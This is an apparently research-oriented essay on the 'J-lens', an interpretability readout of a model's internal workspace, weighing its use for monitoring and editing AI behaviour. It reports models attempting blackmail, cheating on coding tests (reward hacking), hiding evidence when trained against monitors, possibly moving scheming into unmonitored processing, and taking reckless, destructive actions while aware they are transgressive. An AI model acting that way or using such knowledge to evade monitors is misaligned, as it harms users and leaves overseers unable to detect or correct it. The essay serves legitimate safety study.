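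An edit can also make behaviour worse. Removing the signs that Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. That edit is unsuitable as a safety measure, but it was a useful test of what the model's good behaviour depended on.

Even a small effect is enough for a test like this. If the true rate under the edit was 13 in 180 and the runs were independent, 40 runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one blackmail attempt. But a developer who wants to prevent blackmail needs an edit that works nearly every time, including on prompts nobody has tried. So I think partial mediation is a much more serious problem for controlling a model than for investigating one.

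Nanda calls such investigations "model forensics". The investigator comes up with possible reasons for a model's strange behaviour and then checks them. Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting reasons than for confirming them. A swap can help confirm a reason even if it changes the outcome in only some reruns, as long as swapping unrelated words changes it less often.

### Whether training could move a behaviour out of the workspace

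Both the monitoring and the editing figures could change as a model trains. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a misaligned behaviour could become a fixed circuit if training reinforced it enough, and then bypass the J-space as line wrapping does. *No space like J space* goes further, arguing that we should presume a sufficiently capable system under enough selection pressure would hide things by moving them into automatic processing. The post predicts that, for now, this shift will leave traces that developers could look for in earlier versions of the model.

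There is little evidence that language models' skills become automatic with practice, as changing gear does for a human driver. Line wrapping is well practised and absent from the readout, but nobody has shown that the character count was ever in the workspace during wrapping. In the model that learned to cheat at coding, reinforcement learning made words such as "fake" and "secretly" more prominent, which is the opposite of what the driving analogy predicts. However, that was a single model, and its training may have been too short for the behaviour to become automatic.

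Researchers could test the idea by training a model on a new task with an unstated intermediate step, saving versions along the way, and swapping the intermediate concept in each one. If the swap gradually stopped working while the model's accuracy did not drop, the step would probably have moved out of the workspace.

There is more evidence about the effects of penalising a representation during training, though nearly all of it concerns probes. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with penalties based on their internal representations. In most settings, a linear probe refitted to the trained model could still recover the penalised concept. The original probe also stayed largely reliable, as long as no gradient flowed through its score.

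That condition is about how the penalty reaches the model's weights. Suppose a probe scores a cheating solution 0.9. If the score acts only as a negative reward, training makes the model less likely to write that solution. If the gradient also flows through the score, training can change the weights that produced the 0.9, so that the same solution scores 0.2 and the model keeps writing it.

Fel and colleagues found that a linear probe could miss a concept that had shifted to a different direction, disappeared from the layer, or survived in a nonlinear form. Refitting the probe corrects only for the shift in direction. The J-lens is easier to refit because it needs no labelled examples, and Nanda reports that it seems to work well when fitted on as few as ten short texts, so a developer could refit it after every stage of training. But apart from a rescaling step the J-lens is also linear,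 so it would probably miss a nonlinear form too.

The same researchers distinguish between penalising a model for expressing a concept and penalising it for relying on one. In image classifiers that had learned to identify birds partly by the background, they reduced that reliance while leaving the background readable. So training can change how much of a behaviour a representation mediates while leaving the representation readable. If this happened with a word in the J-space, a monitor might show nothing unusual even though a previously effective edit no longer worked.

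*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that even a successful penalty can cause such shifts. It fitted a probe to outputs from three training runs and used it to penalise cheating in further runs. When those runs reused the original random seeds, the measured drift in the model's representations was 0.0. With new seeds it was −0.32, but the penalty still suppressed cheating, so the drift was not visible in the model's behaviour.

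In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report what seems to be the only published measurement of how a J-lens signal changes across reinforcement learning. They trained many versions of Qwen3-8B on programming problems, mostly with a penalty based on a monitor of the model's activations. They then ran 319 solutions, 89 of them cheating, through the original model and 71 trained versions. For each model, they subtracted the average J-lens readout on honest solutions from the average on cheating ones, and they compared each trained version's difference with the original's. The cosine similarity, which would be 1 if the pattern had not changed, averaged 0.95 over the code itself and 0.61 at the end of an added question and answer about whether the model had been truthful.

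The first number is encouraging for monitoring a model while it works. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one averages over hundreds of tokens and the other comes from a single position. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the lens only once, on the original model, so an outdated lens may explain part of the lower figure. The training lasted a few hundred steps at most. Even where the readouts stayed similar, the model may no longer have used the same contents.

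A related debate concerns written reasoning, which many developers monitor for signs of misconduct. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that penalising suspicious reasoning can remove the visible evidence faster than the behaviour. Even training that scores only a model's outputs can make its reasoning less revealing. This is a good reason not to train directly against a monitor one also wants to rely on.

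We don't know whether the J-lens has the same weakness. Mosafer tried penalising harm-related words in the readout, but this barely changed the safety score or the refusals. Reflection training is a less obvious risk. It makes words such as "honestly" and "ethical" more prominent, so their presence in the readout after such training isn't independent evidence that the model is honest.

### What other methods add

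Each alternative captures something the lens misses. Sparse autoencoders aren't limited to the vocabulary, and Nanda expects them to capture more of a model's important concepts, but also many more unimportant ones. They also take more work to train. Natural-language autoencoders and other methods that describe an activation in prose can also express relations between concepts, such as who is deceiving whom.

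A probe can detect a property with no convenient name, such as the nonverbal form of verb tense, but someone has to decide what to look for and collect examples. The probe also has to be read at the right point in the text. Zhou and Tao validated a probe at the end of a model's code, but their training setup read it after an added question about honesty, where its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. Every model trained with it learned to cheat on nearly all its answers.

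Checking an agent's finished work usefully complements reading its activations. Jiang and colleagues measured how often each detector scored a cheating attempt above an honest one on the same problem. When the agent could edit the tests, simple features of the final files did slightly better than activations (0.991 against 0.981). When the tests were read-only, activations did better (0.997 against 0.973). A detector that combined both caught 99% of cheating attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. About a fifth of their transcripts contained cheating. If one in 1,000 did, as in the invented example, only about 9% of the combined detector's flags would be correct.

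A second monitor could therefore catch more misconduct or reduce false alarms, but not both at once. Suppose the developer in the example adds one that catches half of all bad transcripts, whatever their route, and also flags 1% of clean ones. If reviewers read everything that either monitor flags, they find 860 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, but only 4% of the flagged transcripts are bad. If they read only what both monitors flag, 78% of those transcripts are bad, but they find just 360. These figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent, which is optimistic for two methods that read the same activations. Nanda makes a similar point about the J-lens and the prose methods, which both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space.

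Behavioural tests cover every route, because they measure what the model does. But they only include situations that testers think of, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. A low monitor score still can't replace them. In Zhou and Tao's experiments with two other monitors, which estimated how early a model settled on its final answer, the typical score at the end of training was zero in every run, even though the share of answers that cheated ranged from 9% to 94%.

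Nanda also sees the J-lens as a backup to monitoring written reasoning. Hard problems take more steps than a model can complete internally before it has to write something, so it has to write out much of its reasoning. Larger models can do more of it internally, and he does not expect monitoring written reasoning to "work forever". The lens may also become less useful in future models that reason in vectors instead of words, because long training to reason this way could move their representations away from language.

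### Whether reading the workspace is enough

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens a useful addition to the auditing toolkit, but they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient or that every sophisticated plan must be represented there. They argue for using the lens partly because its readouts take little compute and a person can read them directly, so a developer could use it on a large scale to pick out transcripts for review.

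Nanda would not be surprised if the lens did not help in any given investigation, but he says that hardly any interpretability method would meet a stricter standard. One of the paper's case studies impressed him because he would have missed the explanation himself. The model was given fabricated search results, and the readout included words such as "fake", "poison" and "injection", which suggested that the model suspected a prompt injection (text planted in a document to override a model's instructions). If the lens showed an unspoken suspicion of being tested, he would become more confident "by a moderate amount" that the model had noticed the test.

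Others are more hopeful. Dehaene and Naccache describe decoding the J-space as a form of "mind reading" that is crucial for aligning a model with ethical behaviour. In an IBM article, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, Bergmann (2026) presents the lens as a way to see what influenced an answer, which written reasoning often leaves out. He also says the research lets us understand when we can trust language models.

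*No space like J space* takes a position between these, treating the lens as one of several layers of defence. It argues that even if a model could hide its scheming in automatic processing, scheming would be much harder without explicit reasoning.

Nobody here claims that the lens shows everything, so these positions are closer than they sound, except on Bergmann's point about trust. Trusting a model because of its readouts means inferring something from the absence of alarming words, which is the weakest inference the lens supports. Anthropic itself says that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does.

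### Readouts in system cards

Developers publish system cards that describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's 2026 cards use internal readouts as supporting evidence, alongside tests of behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. But the awareness evidently didn't prevent the actions, and the report doesn't establish whether it affected them at all. One way to find out would be to suppress the relevant representations and count the reckless actions again.

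Anthropic also uses edits for testing. Its February system card describes several evaluations run with the model's internal representations of test awareness inhibited, including automated audits of its behaviour, tests for deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge. Including the knowledge test makes sense because a changed score could mean that the edit had damaged the model or that the model had been holding back. The card also has a section on estimating awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

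It isn't clear how much of this evidence, if any, comes from the J-lens. The February and June cards came out before the July paper, and Anthropic was already using sparse autoencoders and other methods for the same purposes. Nanda hopes to see J-lens results in later cards.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify. It says that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever never reaches the text, and that the card underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. The J-lens could help with both problems. The critique also says that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The lens wouldn't fix that if another Claude model interpreted the readouts, as Opus 4.6 did in the paper's automated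 investigations.

In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.
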